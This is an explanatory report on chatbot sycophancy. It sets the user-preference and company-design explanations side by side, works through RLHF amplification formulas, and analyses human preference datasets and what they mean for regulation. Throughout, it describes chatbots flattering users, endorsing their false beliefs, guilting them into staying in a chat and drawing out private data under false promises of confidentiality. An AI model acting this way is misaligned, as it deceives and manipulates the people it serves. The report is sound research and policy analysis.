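# Why consumer chatbots flatter and manipulate: user preferences, company design and what follows for regulation

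## The behaviour and the rival explanations of it

Consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude often agree with users, praise their work and take their side in quarrels, even when the user is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. They disagree about its cause, and both main explanations appear on one abstract page in *Science*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that people trusted and preferred flattering models, which "creates perverse incentives for sycophancy to persist". In the editor's summary beside the abstract, Ekeoma Uzogara writes that the behaviour "has been designed to increase user engagement".

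Flattery may persist because companies are following what their customers like, or because companies designed it to target those customers. Cheng and colleagues measured how eleven models answer and how 2,405 people react to such answers, but did not examine how any company built its model, so their study cannot settle which explanation is right. The difference matters for regulation because some laws require a regulator to show what a company intended or knew, while others require only proof of what its product did.

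### What the terms mean

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or deferring to a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. For example, a chatbot is being sycophantic if a user asks for an honest opinion of a clumsy short story and it calls the story brilliant. The same reply would be fair if the story were brilliant.

This is why agreement alone does not count. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), uses an automated grader that first labels each claim a user makes as valid, refuted, unsupported, open to expert dispute, a matter of faith, or a private experience that nobody else can check. The grader then places the chatbot's reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that warranted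 correction. Flatly disputing a correct claim is the opposite error. Studies that only count how often a model sides with its user cannot separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement, and will overstate the problem wherever users are mostly right.

The word "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted them by whether the chatbot defers to the user's position (a factual claim, an opinion) or to the user as a person (their talent, their feelings), and by whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Forty-four of the papers studied chatbots openly deferring to users on checkable facts. Only one studied chatbots quietly lowering their standards to suit a user's supposed ability. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem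 in current systems. The experts reliably recognised open flattery as sycophantic, but did not reliably recognise softened criticism or a reassuring tone as such.

How sycophantic a model appears depends on which behaviour is tested. Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic model covered by SycEval, which tests whether models change their answers when a user objects, but the least sycophantic covered by ELEPHANT, which tests how far models protect a user's self-image when giving advice. Ye and colleagues also cite work showing that agreement and praise have separable representations inside a model, so researchers can increase one without the other. An explanation that holds for one form of sycophancy may therefore fail for another, and some of the disagreement over causes is probably between people explaining different behaviours.

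Dictionaries define sycophancy as insincere praise of the powerful for personal gain. AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive from the definition. Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in what models produce, because most experiments don't show intent. A finding that a chatbot is sycophantic therefore doesn't establish whether anyone meant it to be.

Manipulation means influencing a user by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. A chatbot can do this without agreeing with anything the user says. It can make the user feel guilty for ending a chat, or draw out personal information by promising to keep it "just between us" while the company receives the data. 404 Media reports the second example from a study of chatbot design.

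Critics often class such tricks as dark patterns, designs that lead users to act against their own wishes or interests to the provider's benefit. The term dates from 2010, and a standard example is an unsubscribe link that is hard to find. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2026) reviewed hundreds of existing taxonomies and listed 37 dark patterns applicable to chatbots, including both general assistants and companion apps such as Replika. Companies sell companion apps mainly for friendship, romance or role play. CDT aimed to establish which patterns are possible in a chatbot, not how often companies use them.

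Writers disagree on whether a dark pattern has to be deliberate. Huffington's TIME opinion piece *The Problem With AI Flattering Us* (2026) describes dark patterns as intentional deceptions. The engineer Goedecke argues in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that if an unsubscribe button breaks, the user does not care whether the company broke it on purpose.

### How a consumer chatbot is made

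Companies build chatbots in stages, and people's choices affect nearly every stage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly complete outline of the process. The post is about a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

A chatbot starts as a base model, which is trained on an enormous body of writing and learns only to predict text. The people who wrote the text and the developer who selected it influence the model at this stage, but users do not.

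Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The company first trains it on example answers written by people or existing models. If an older chatbot wrote them, the new one can pick up its manner. The company then uses reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt several times, the company scores the answers, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI says these scores, or reward signals, can reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules for model behaviour and liked by users. The company also decides how much each signal counts, and according to OpenAI this weighting shapes the model's final behaviour.

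Human approval often enters training through a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between answers and can then score new answers on its own. Training a chatbot this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people may be paid crowdworkers, members of the public voting on an open comparison site, or the product's own users pressing thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Sometimes another language model grades the answers against written criteria instead. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write such criteria for twenty pleasant-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy in the request. They chose the values because graders applying them seemed likely to favour flattery. For "social harmony", the criteria rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

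Before a release, the company may run an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of people using a different version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. Such results help the company decide which version to release, so they can matter even if they are never used in training.

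A chatbot's behaviour also depends on what is added to the trained model. A system prompt, a set of standing instructions given to the model before the user's messages, can change its tone overnight. Personalisation adds stored facts about the user, or past conversations, to the model's input. The interface adds social cues. Tech Policy Press describes chatbots that appear to type, pause as if in thought or use phrases such as "I remember". A typing animation is a designer's choice rather than a result of training on user preferences, though the designer may have kept it because it did well in an A/B test.

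### The competing explanations

According to the user-preference account, harmful flattery arises because users reward it and training follows their approval. In its strongest form, this account does not assume bad faith by anyone. A company cannot write down in advance a good answer to every question, so it asks people which answers they prefer, and people like to hear that they are right. Training can turn even a modest preference for such answers into a general trait of the chatbot. A company that trained the trait out would have a product its customers enjoy less.

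In Axios' *AI sycophancy*, Julia Freeland Fisher of the Clayton Christensen Institute, a think tank, argues that AI makers are responding to consumers. When people constantly risk being judged online, she says, it is "no surprise that there's demand for flattery". The researchers Hall and Hart also lean towards this explanation, according to Lee's (2026) Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. In their experiment, people preferred a validating chatbot to a challenging one, and an ordinary chatbot had much the same effect on them as the validating one. Lee goes further and calls agreeable AI the accumulated result of choices by people who want agreement. Google DeepMind, in a statement for the news article *AI chatbots tell users what they want to hear, and that's problematic*, called sycophancy a possible "byproduct" of training models to be helpful.

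The company-design account holds that harmful flattery or manipulation arises from choices companies make to raise use or revenue. Its best argument is that users' approval affects a model only through channels that a company has built and weighted, and that the company gains from the extra use while the user bears the harm. Goedecke calls sycophancy "largely deliberate, in service of maximizing benchmarks and user retention". These benchmarks are public leaderboards on which anonymous visitors pick the answer they like better, so a developer that wants a high rank has a reason to train for pleasing answers. The anthropologist Webb Keane, whom Huffington quotes in TIME, compares sycophancy to infinite scrolling and calls it a strategy to produce addictive behaviour.

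Public officials have taken up versions of this account. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges in a complaint against OpenAI that ChatGPT panders to users' views to keep them using it longer and gather more training data, as Legal Daily's *美佛罗里达州总检察长起诉OpenAI* (2026) reports. Eight states sued the company under consumer protection laws that October, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). OpenAI denies the motive. "Our goal isn't to hold your attention," it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). In the same post, it said that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which is a measure of engagement. OpenAI takes a return visit as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters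 them, and return visits alone are not enough to tell which reason applies.

The word "design" covers two different claims here. Caleb Sponheim of the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group told Axios that "it is up to us to decide what those rewards are", which is a claim about control. Keane and Uthmeier make a claim about motive. Companies could control the rewards without setting them in order to flatter anyone.

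A middle position, which rests on that difference, is that companies want growth, know that flattery may come with it, and accept the risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reasons in BusinessGhana's *How AI chatbots keep you chatting* that companies have an incentive to increase use, so users' liking for sycophancy indirectly becomes an incentive to supply it. Four former US government technologists similarly write in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) that OpenAI gave user satisfaction more weight in the April 2025 update and launched it despite some testers' misgivings. Adler adds that what users like in small doses can lead to "bigger cascades of behavior that they actually don't like". A person may press thumbs-up on each compliment and still regret their combined effect, which is a problem for the user-preference account because it tends to treat a click as showing what the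 user wants.

Part of the behaviour may also arise before anyone votes on a model's answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 13 open checkpoints, which are versions of models saved at successive points in training. Every base model already deferred to a claim placed in its prompt. Every post-trained model also dropped stated answers because the user objected, a behaviour largely absent from base models. In work cited in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), one model began to follow a suggested answer very early in pretraining, within a few billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

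*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) argues from similar measurements that sycophancy is largely in place once a model has learned from example answers, before training on people's preferences begins. It concludes that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible than users' preferences. This supports the claim about control more than the claim about motive, because a company that carried flattery over from its training text did not necessarily do so to increase use, though it may have left it in for that reason.

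### Grades of responsibility and the evidence for them

Whether a company "designed" flattery sounds like a yes-or-no question, but the answer has degrees. Four cases cover the range.

| Grade | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The company wanted the trait because it raises use or revenue | An instruction or target that calls for more flattery |
| Known and accepted | The company knew of the trait and released the product anyway | A test result or warning before launch, and a decision to proceed |
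| Foreseeable but not tested for | The company had reason to expect the trait and did not check | Earlier research or internal discussion, and no relevant test before launch |
| Not foreseeable | The company had no reason to expect the trait | No earlier research, complaint or warning that pointed to it |

Few companies could now claim the last of these for sycophancy in general. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that leading assistants, including their own company's, were sycophantic to varying degrees. The defence is stronger when a particular change has unexpected effects. OpenAI says that several changes in its withdrawn update had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model flatter users when combined. But the company also says that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and that no pre-launch evaluation tracked it, which points to at least the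 third grade.

Researchers can test each explanation. If the user-preference account is right, people should choose the validating answer even when the user's claim is mistaken, and training on those choices should make a model more sycophantic. If the behaviour comes from pretraining, base models should already show it. Testing the claim about company motives requires internal records. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of questions from three former US consumer protection officials, suggests what to request, such as records of A/B tests that compared how sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions affected retention, or of executive pay that depends on daily messages per user.

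Flattery by models built with little commercial motive is more informative about the two main accounts than evidence that users enjoy flattery or that companies profit from it. Users' enjoyment fits both accounts, since a company could exploit that taste only if it existed, and a company can profit from flattery without profit having been the reason for it. Yang and colleagues found high rates of sycophancy in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, open models from a non-profit research institute, so a developer can end up with a flattering model without having a mass-market product to defend. This evidence is not conclusive because, as Yang and colleagues point out, commercial companies' models wrote a sizable portion of the example answers and may have passed on habits from their own preference training.

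The two main accounts can both be true, since a company chooses which user signals to train on. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI chose to add a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The preferences a company measures also depend in part on which people it asks and what it asks them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared sets of human choices in cases where the user had made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim. Voters on an open ranking site tended to prefer the more validating reply, while annotators from five countries, in a project built to study diverse values, slightly preferred the less validating one.

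Goedecke quotes the technology executive Mikhail Parakhin, whose team considered letting users see and edit the profiles the system kept on them when it first gave a chatbot memory. People objected to lines such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the team hid the profiles. Parakhin says the same sensitivity led to what he calls "the extreme sycophancy RLHF". The developers were responding to users, but they chose to hide the profiles and to train for flattery.

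## Theory: how training on approval amplifies flattery

According to the user-preference account, training can turn users' modest liking for agreeable answers into a general trait of a chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the mathematical conditions for this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study one form of sycophancy, agreement with a false belief the user has stated or implied, and compare a model before and after training on a reward.

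### What the training maximises

A model gives each possible answer to a prompt some probability. Write p(y) for the probability of answer y before training, q(y) for its probability afterwards, and r(y) for the reward it earns. The standard objective in RLHF is to find the q that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average reward under q − (1/β) × KL(q, p)

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A large β makes the penalty small, so the model can move further from the starting model to increase reward.

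Shapira and colleagues call the starting model the "base policy", but it is usually not a base model. In their experiments, it had already learned from example answers.

The objective has an exact solution:

q(y) = p(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(βr), which is larger for answers with a higher reward. It then divides by Z, the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, so the probabilities add up to one. An answer the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero.

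### When agreement becomes more common

Let g be any feature of an answer, for example g = 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and g = 0 if it corrects it. Theorem 1 of the paper gives the change that training causes in the average of g:

average of g after training − average before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers. It is positive when answers with the feature have a larger e^(βr), on average, than answers without it, so agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than the others.

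If every answer either agrees or corrects, the formula becomes simpler:

change in the share that agree = p₁ × p₀ × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p₁ and p₀ are the starting shares of agreeing and correcting answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) within each group.

One of the paper's test prompts asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and the user suggests, wrongly, that it can. Suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers agree and 70% correct the user, that agreement earns a reward of 1, and that correction earns 0.5. At β = 2 the calculation runs as follows:

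- The multiplier is e^(2 × 1) = 7.39 for agreeing answers and e^(2 × 0.5) = 2.72 for corrections.
- Multiplying the starting shares gives 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 and 0.7 × 2.72 = 1.90.
- These add up to Z = 4.12, so the new share of agreeing answers is 2.22 / 4.12, or about 54%.

At β = 4, the multipliers are 54.60 for agreeing and 7.39 for correcting. The products are 16.38 and 5.17, and Z is 21.55. Agreement rises to about 76%, so the model has gone from usually correcting the user to usually agreeing, even though the reward for agreeing is the same.

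Now suppose both kinds of answer earn 1. At β = 2 both multipliers are 7.39, the products are 2.22 and 5.17, and 2.22 / 7.39 is again 30%. The same happens at any value of β, because multiplying both groups by the same number and rescaling does not change their shares.

When β is small, the change is roughly β × p₁ × p₀ × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting). Shapira and colleagues call the difference in brackets the mean reward gap. For small β, agreement therefore grows if the gap is positive and shrinks if it is negative. In the example, β = 0.1 raises agreement by about one percentage point.

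Under stronger pressure, the averages can be misleading because e^(βr) grows so fast that a few highly rewarded answers can outweigh all the others. The paper proves this with a case in which agreement always earns 1, while corrections usually earn 0 and occasionally earn a large reward. The last column below gives numbers for that case.

| Pressure (β) | Agreement if corrections earn 0.5 | Agreement if corrections also earn 1 | Agreement if 1 correction in 100 earns 3 and the rest earn 0 |
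|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 30% | 49% |
| 2 | 54% | 30% | 39% |
| 3 | 66% | 30% | 9% |
| 4 | 76% | 30% | 1% |

In the last column, corrections score only 0.03 on average, so agreement rises at first. By β = 3, the rare correction dominates and agreement has fallen well below its starting point.

Training can also make rare bad answers common. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model whose bad answers are very rare but score slightly too high with an automated judge. If bad answers make up 1% of answers and score 1 point more than good ones, they reach half of all answers at a β of about 4.6. The judge would look well calibrated to a developer who checked it on the starting model's typical answers, since 99% of those are good, and the developer could miss the flattery that training later brings out.

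The factor p₁ × p₀ explains why a model that is already sure of its answer hardly changes. It is 0.21 for a model that agrees 30% of the time, but only about 0.01 for a model that agrees 1% of the time. With the original rewards and β = 2, the first model goes from 30% to 54%, while the second goes from 1% to 2.7%. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for the open model Qwen3-8B, which began with a strong tendency to disagree and shifted only slowly when researchers rewarded it for sycophantic answers. Under higher pressure, at β = 10, the model that started at 1% would agree about 60% of the time, so Shapira and colleagues' claim that confidence "effectively eliminates" amplification is too strong in such cases.

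Developers can also use a reward without any further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. The corresponding theorem has the same shape as Theorem 1:

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, so a larger N concentrates the weight on the top scorers. In the worked example, the system returns a correction only if all N answers are corrections. With N = 4, that happens 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of the time, so the user gets an agreeing answer 76% of the time.

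### How raters' bias gets into the reward

The example assumed that agreement earns more. In RLHF that difference has to come from people's choices, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. It gives each answer a score and sets the probability that people choose answer A over answer B at

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two answers have equal scores, people choose each one half the time. When the scores differ by 0.5, as in the worked example, people choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Training a reward model reverses this calculation by finding the scores that best explain people's choices. A 62–38 preference among raters is therefore enough to produce the rise from 30% to 76%.

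Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap in mean reward between the two groups. For these mixed pairs, Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic, the average of log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the statistic equals the mean reward gap. Otherwise, a positive statistic still guarantees a positive gap if it is large compared with the reward model's errors on mixed pairs.

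Training does not always amplify agreement when raters choose it most of the time. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its mean reward is slightly lower than the correction's, because the reward model has to give the bad answer a very low score to fit its near-certain losses. This protects against sycophancy only when optimization pressure is very weak, because above a β of about 0.1 the ordinary agreeing answers outweigh the bad one and agreement starts to grow.

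Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters may prefer an answer that endorses a user's mistake. Some raters choose the more supportive reply even when they know better, while others share the user's misconception and choose the answer they believe. The paper conjectures that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but it does not test this. The conjecture is relevant to products such as ChatGPT, whose users rate replies to their own messages.

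The same mathematics applies to other biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) separately makes a consistent argument about amplification, but it concerns changes in the raters' state rather than agreement with the user. The sycophancy argument depends on real raters favoring agreement, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that bias to be weak and uneven across three datasets.

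### Reward gaps in working models

Shapira and colleagues looked for the gap in three open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers from a model told to support the user and 64 from a model told to be accurate, then scored them all with the reward models.

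For roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreeing with the user earned a higher reward on average than correcting them. The share was slightly higher for "Are you sure?" challenges and similar across the three reward models. Correction earned more on most prompts, and the theory predicts that training on those prompts would make a model less sycophantic.

To test the predicted direction, they split the prompts by whether agreement scored higher and applied best-of-N selection to a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. They also found that a version of that model that other developers had trained further by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic.

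The best-of-N test is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers measured the gap on one set of answers and the change in behaviour on another. The 30–40% figure is less reliable. Answers written under an instruction to be supportive may also sound warmer or more assertive, and the reward models may have scored that style rather than the agreement. In some of the listed prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing would be right. The three reward models are also small, and the paper notes that companies often use much larger ones trained on private data.

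### Penalising agreement

If a gap in the reward causes the problem, a developer can subtract the gap. Shapira and colleagues propose the corrected reward r − λA, where A is 1 if the answer agrees with a false belief and 0 otherwise. They then ask for the smallest change to ordinary training that stops agreement from rising above its starting level, and prove that the right penalty is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

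In the worked example, this penalty comes to 0.5 at every β. Agreement then earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as correction, so its share stays at 30%. Any sycophancy the model had at the start therefore remains.

The paper does not test the penalty. It suggests using a single average λ because calculating one for every prompt would be impractical at scale. Either way, the developer needs a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know when the user is wrong. If the detector is faulty, the model can learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

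Others have tried similar penalties with some success. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, subtracted a measure of sycophancy from the reward, which made the responses chosen by best-of-N selection less sycophantic. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained five models on a reward with several parts, one of which penalised hedging and agreement with the user's asserted opinion. Sycophancy fell in all five, by up to 17 points on a test where the prompt includes a suggested wrong answer. In early runs, however, the models collapsed into short, non-committal replies, and the researchers had to add a preparatory training stage and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model.

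The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. In early A/B tests against the latest version of GPT-4o, the previous model, GPT-5's replies were sycophantic 69% less often for free users and 75% less often for paying users. The two models also differed in other ways, so the reward signal may not explain the whole drop.

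### What the theory settles about the cause

In this framework, optimisation can amplify a bias already in the reward but cannot create one. When the reward comes from people's choices, so does the direction of the model's drift, which supports the user-preference account.

How far the model drifts depends on the company's choices. In the worked example, the raters' preference stays at 62%, but agreement ends at 54% or 76% depending on the pressure the company sets, and at 30% if the company applies the penalty. This supports the company-design account's claim about control.

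The developer also chooses the reward, which can make a model more or less sycophantic. Papadatos and Freedman found that best-of-N selection with an open reward model called Starling made answers less sycophantic even without a penalty, possibly because Starling's training data came from a language model instead of people. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports a reduction from a reward computed from the model's own outputs, with no human ratings. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an automated judge could also make a model somewhat more sycophantic, depending on the wording of the judge's criteria.

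A developer can measure the reward gap before training by scoring answers that agree with the user against answers that correct the user on the same prompts. The check takes few enough resources that academics have run it on public models, so a company that trains on user approval has little excuse for skipping it. The mathematics cannot establish motive, because the same equation applies whether the company wanted the flattery or overlooked it.

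These conclusions depend on idealising assumptions. The analysis of reward learning assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to learn any pattern of scores, but real reward models learn from limited data. The analysis of training assumes that it reaches the exact optimum, which Dandapanthula and colleagues also describe as a simplifying assumption, but real training only approximates the formula.

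The theory also treats each prompt separately, whereas what a real model learns from one prompt affects its responses to others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that raters may reward agreement mostly where the user is right, and that a model could still learn from this to agree in general. Sycophancy could then spread to prompts where the reward is higher for correcting the user.

Another limit is that the theorems describe a change from a starting point, such as the 30% assumed in the example, without explaining that starting point. If most sycophancy is present before preference training, as Yang and colleagues found in three open models, the amplification mechanism may be real but account for only a small part of the sycophancy.

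A rival theory explains flattery without any reward for agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable on every topic as it is on the advertised ones. Users do not know how reliable the chatbot is on their own topic, but they can check its answers. If they check all answers equally often, the company does best with a chatbot that exaggerates, because well-informed sources give bolder answers. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, the company does best with a chatbot that moves some answers towards what users already believe, because users check those answers less and find fewer errors.

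In one numerical example, the advertised precision is 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the true precision on the user's topic is 0.3. Users check about a quarter of surprising answers and hardly any expected ones. The company then does best by slanting about 85% of answers towards the user's view. Cheng and Reshidi conclude that removing rewards for agreement from training would not remove this incentive. Their result is purely theoretical, and they offer no evidence that any company reasons this way. If one did, its chatbot would flatter users for commercial reasons, but an investigator searching the company's records for a reward on agreement would find none.

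## Records of which answers people choose

The amplification argument depends on people's choices favouring flattery. Researchers can check this because several organisations have published large collections of these choices. On average, people pick the answer that sides with the user slightly more often, but this preference varies widely with who is choosing and what the user has claimed.

### Where the claim comes from

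Earlier writers had suspected that human feedback rewards flattery. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in the records. They worked at Anthropic and used the company's HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowdworkers saw two answers and picked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts people's choices from the features:

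probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is 1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if both show it equally. Each α is the weight people seem to give that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the score calculated from named features.

The model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. A single feature could change an answer's probability of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. People also favoured truthful answers.

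This analysis gives "matches the user's views" one average weight across all conversations, including those where the user is right, so it cannot show whether people prefer answers that agree with them when they are wrong.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and paired a persuasive answer endorsing each one with an answer that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They chose each endorsement from 4,096 generated candidates by taking the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 did worse. It scored the endorsement above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time, and for the hardest misconceptions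 it scored the endorsement above an explained correction 45% of the time.

The crowdworkers in this experiment did not hold the misconceptions themselves. Their mistakes show that people can be fooled by a well-written falsehood, which is different from enjoying flattery.

The Claude 2 reward model also had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning, but two of the three forms measured fell when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. They concluded that human preferences were "likely" responsible "in part" for sycophancy. Later papers often left out these qualifiers, and Yang and colleagues complain that researchers have widely repeated the explanation without testing it against earlier stages of training.

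### Separating deserved agreement from flattery

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to fill the gap by checking whether the user was right. They used data from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors type a prompt and vote between answers from two unnamed models. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, 41,783 in all.

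A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged whether each claim was valid and placed each reply on the study's seven-step scale. The middle steps matter because a reply can flatter without saying "you're right". In one example from the study, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the chatbot answers that the science is "complex and still debated". The reply doesn't endorse the claim, but it counts as implicit agreement because there is strong evidence against a link.

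The main measure is how often the chosen answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable. For Community Alignment, the researchers compared the chosen answer with each of the other three. The last column below leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable answer won, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
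| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

Ties in agreeableness are the most common result in every dataset. In Community Alignment, the chosen answer was more agreeable than all three alternatives only 5.3% of the time. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena differ mostly because ties are more common in one than in the other. When one answer was more agreeable, people in both datasets chose it equally often.

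The next table splits the gap by the kind of claim the user made.

| What the user claimed | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct factual claim | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| A valid claim about their own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| A disputed moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| A mistaken moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

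Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That is fair for HH-RLHF, where the gap shrinks to 3.4% when the user is morally mistaken. It fits Chatbot Arena much less well, because the gap there is largest for mistaken moral claims, where a chatbot ought to push back.

These figures need some caution because the researchers report any category with more than 100 comparisons and give no margins of error for the gaps. With only 100 comparisons, half of them ties, a gap of 23% would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The Chatbot Arena gap would still be distinguishable from zero, but the true gap for Community Alignment, reported as −2.3%, could easily be zero.

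People generally preferred validation more strongly when the user sounded defensive or treated the matter as settled. When users on Chatbot Arena made a mistaken claim but invited criticism, the gap was −3.5%, so voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The effect of stakes was less consistent. As the possible harm from wrongly agreeing rose from low to high, the gap roughly doubled in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8% to 16.3%, but fell in HH-RLHF, from 12.5% to 2.9%.

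A stricter test counts only replies that the grader flagged as inappropriate agreement. In most pairs, the grader gave both answers the same verdict. When it flagged only one, people chose that answer 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. If the answers differed in nothing else, a 58% preference would raise a model's rate of agreement from 30% to about 60% at β = 4, by Shapira and colleagues' formula.

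People more clearly disliked being wrongly contradicted. When only one of two answers in Chatbot Arena challenged a user who was right, voters rejected that answer 74% of the time. This preference is reasonable, but it may still contribute to sycophancy, because a model that learns not to challenge users who are right could also become reluctant to correct those who are wrong.

### How reliable the grading is

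All these results depend on an automated grader. To check it, three of the researchers labelled 299 replies, discussed their disagreements and compared the majority labels with the grader's. They matched on 275 replies, or 92%. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement where the human majority did not, so it probably overstates how common the problem is. Five experienced annotators labelled a separate set of 99 replies, and the grader matched their labels on 92 of them.

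These accuracy figures are for a yes-or-no verdict on inappropriate agreement, while the main gaps rely on a seven-step scale, on which graders disagree much more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro also grade many of the same pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Any two of the three graders agreed on which answer was more validating, or that the two were equal, only 54% to 61% of the time.

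The overall gap stayed positive in every dataset under all three graders, so the direction of the result seems sound, but its size is less certain. Random grading errors tend to shrink a gap because they blur the difference between winning and losing answers, so the true preference for agreement may be somewhat stronger than the tables show.

All the researchers worked at Meta, which runs consumer chatbots and so has a commercial interest in this question. Three of them also helped to build Community Alignment, the dataset that performs best in the study. But the results are not entirely in Meta's favour. If people's choices show little preference for flattery, it is harder for a company to excuse flattery by saying that its users asked for it. The study's other two experiments point to automated judges and personalisation, both of which companies control, as possible sources.

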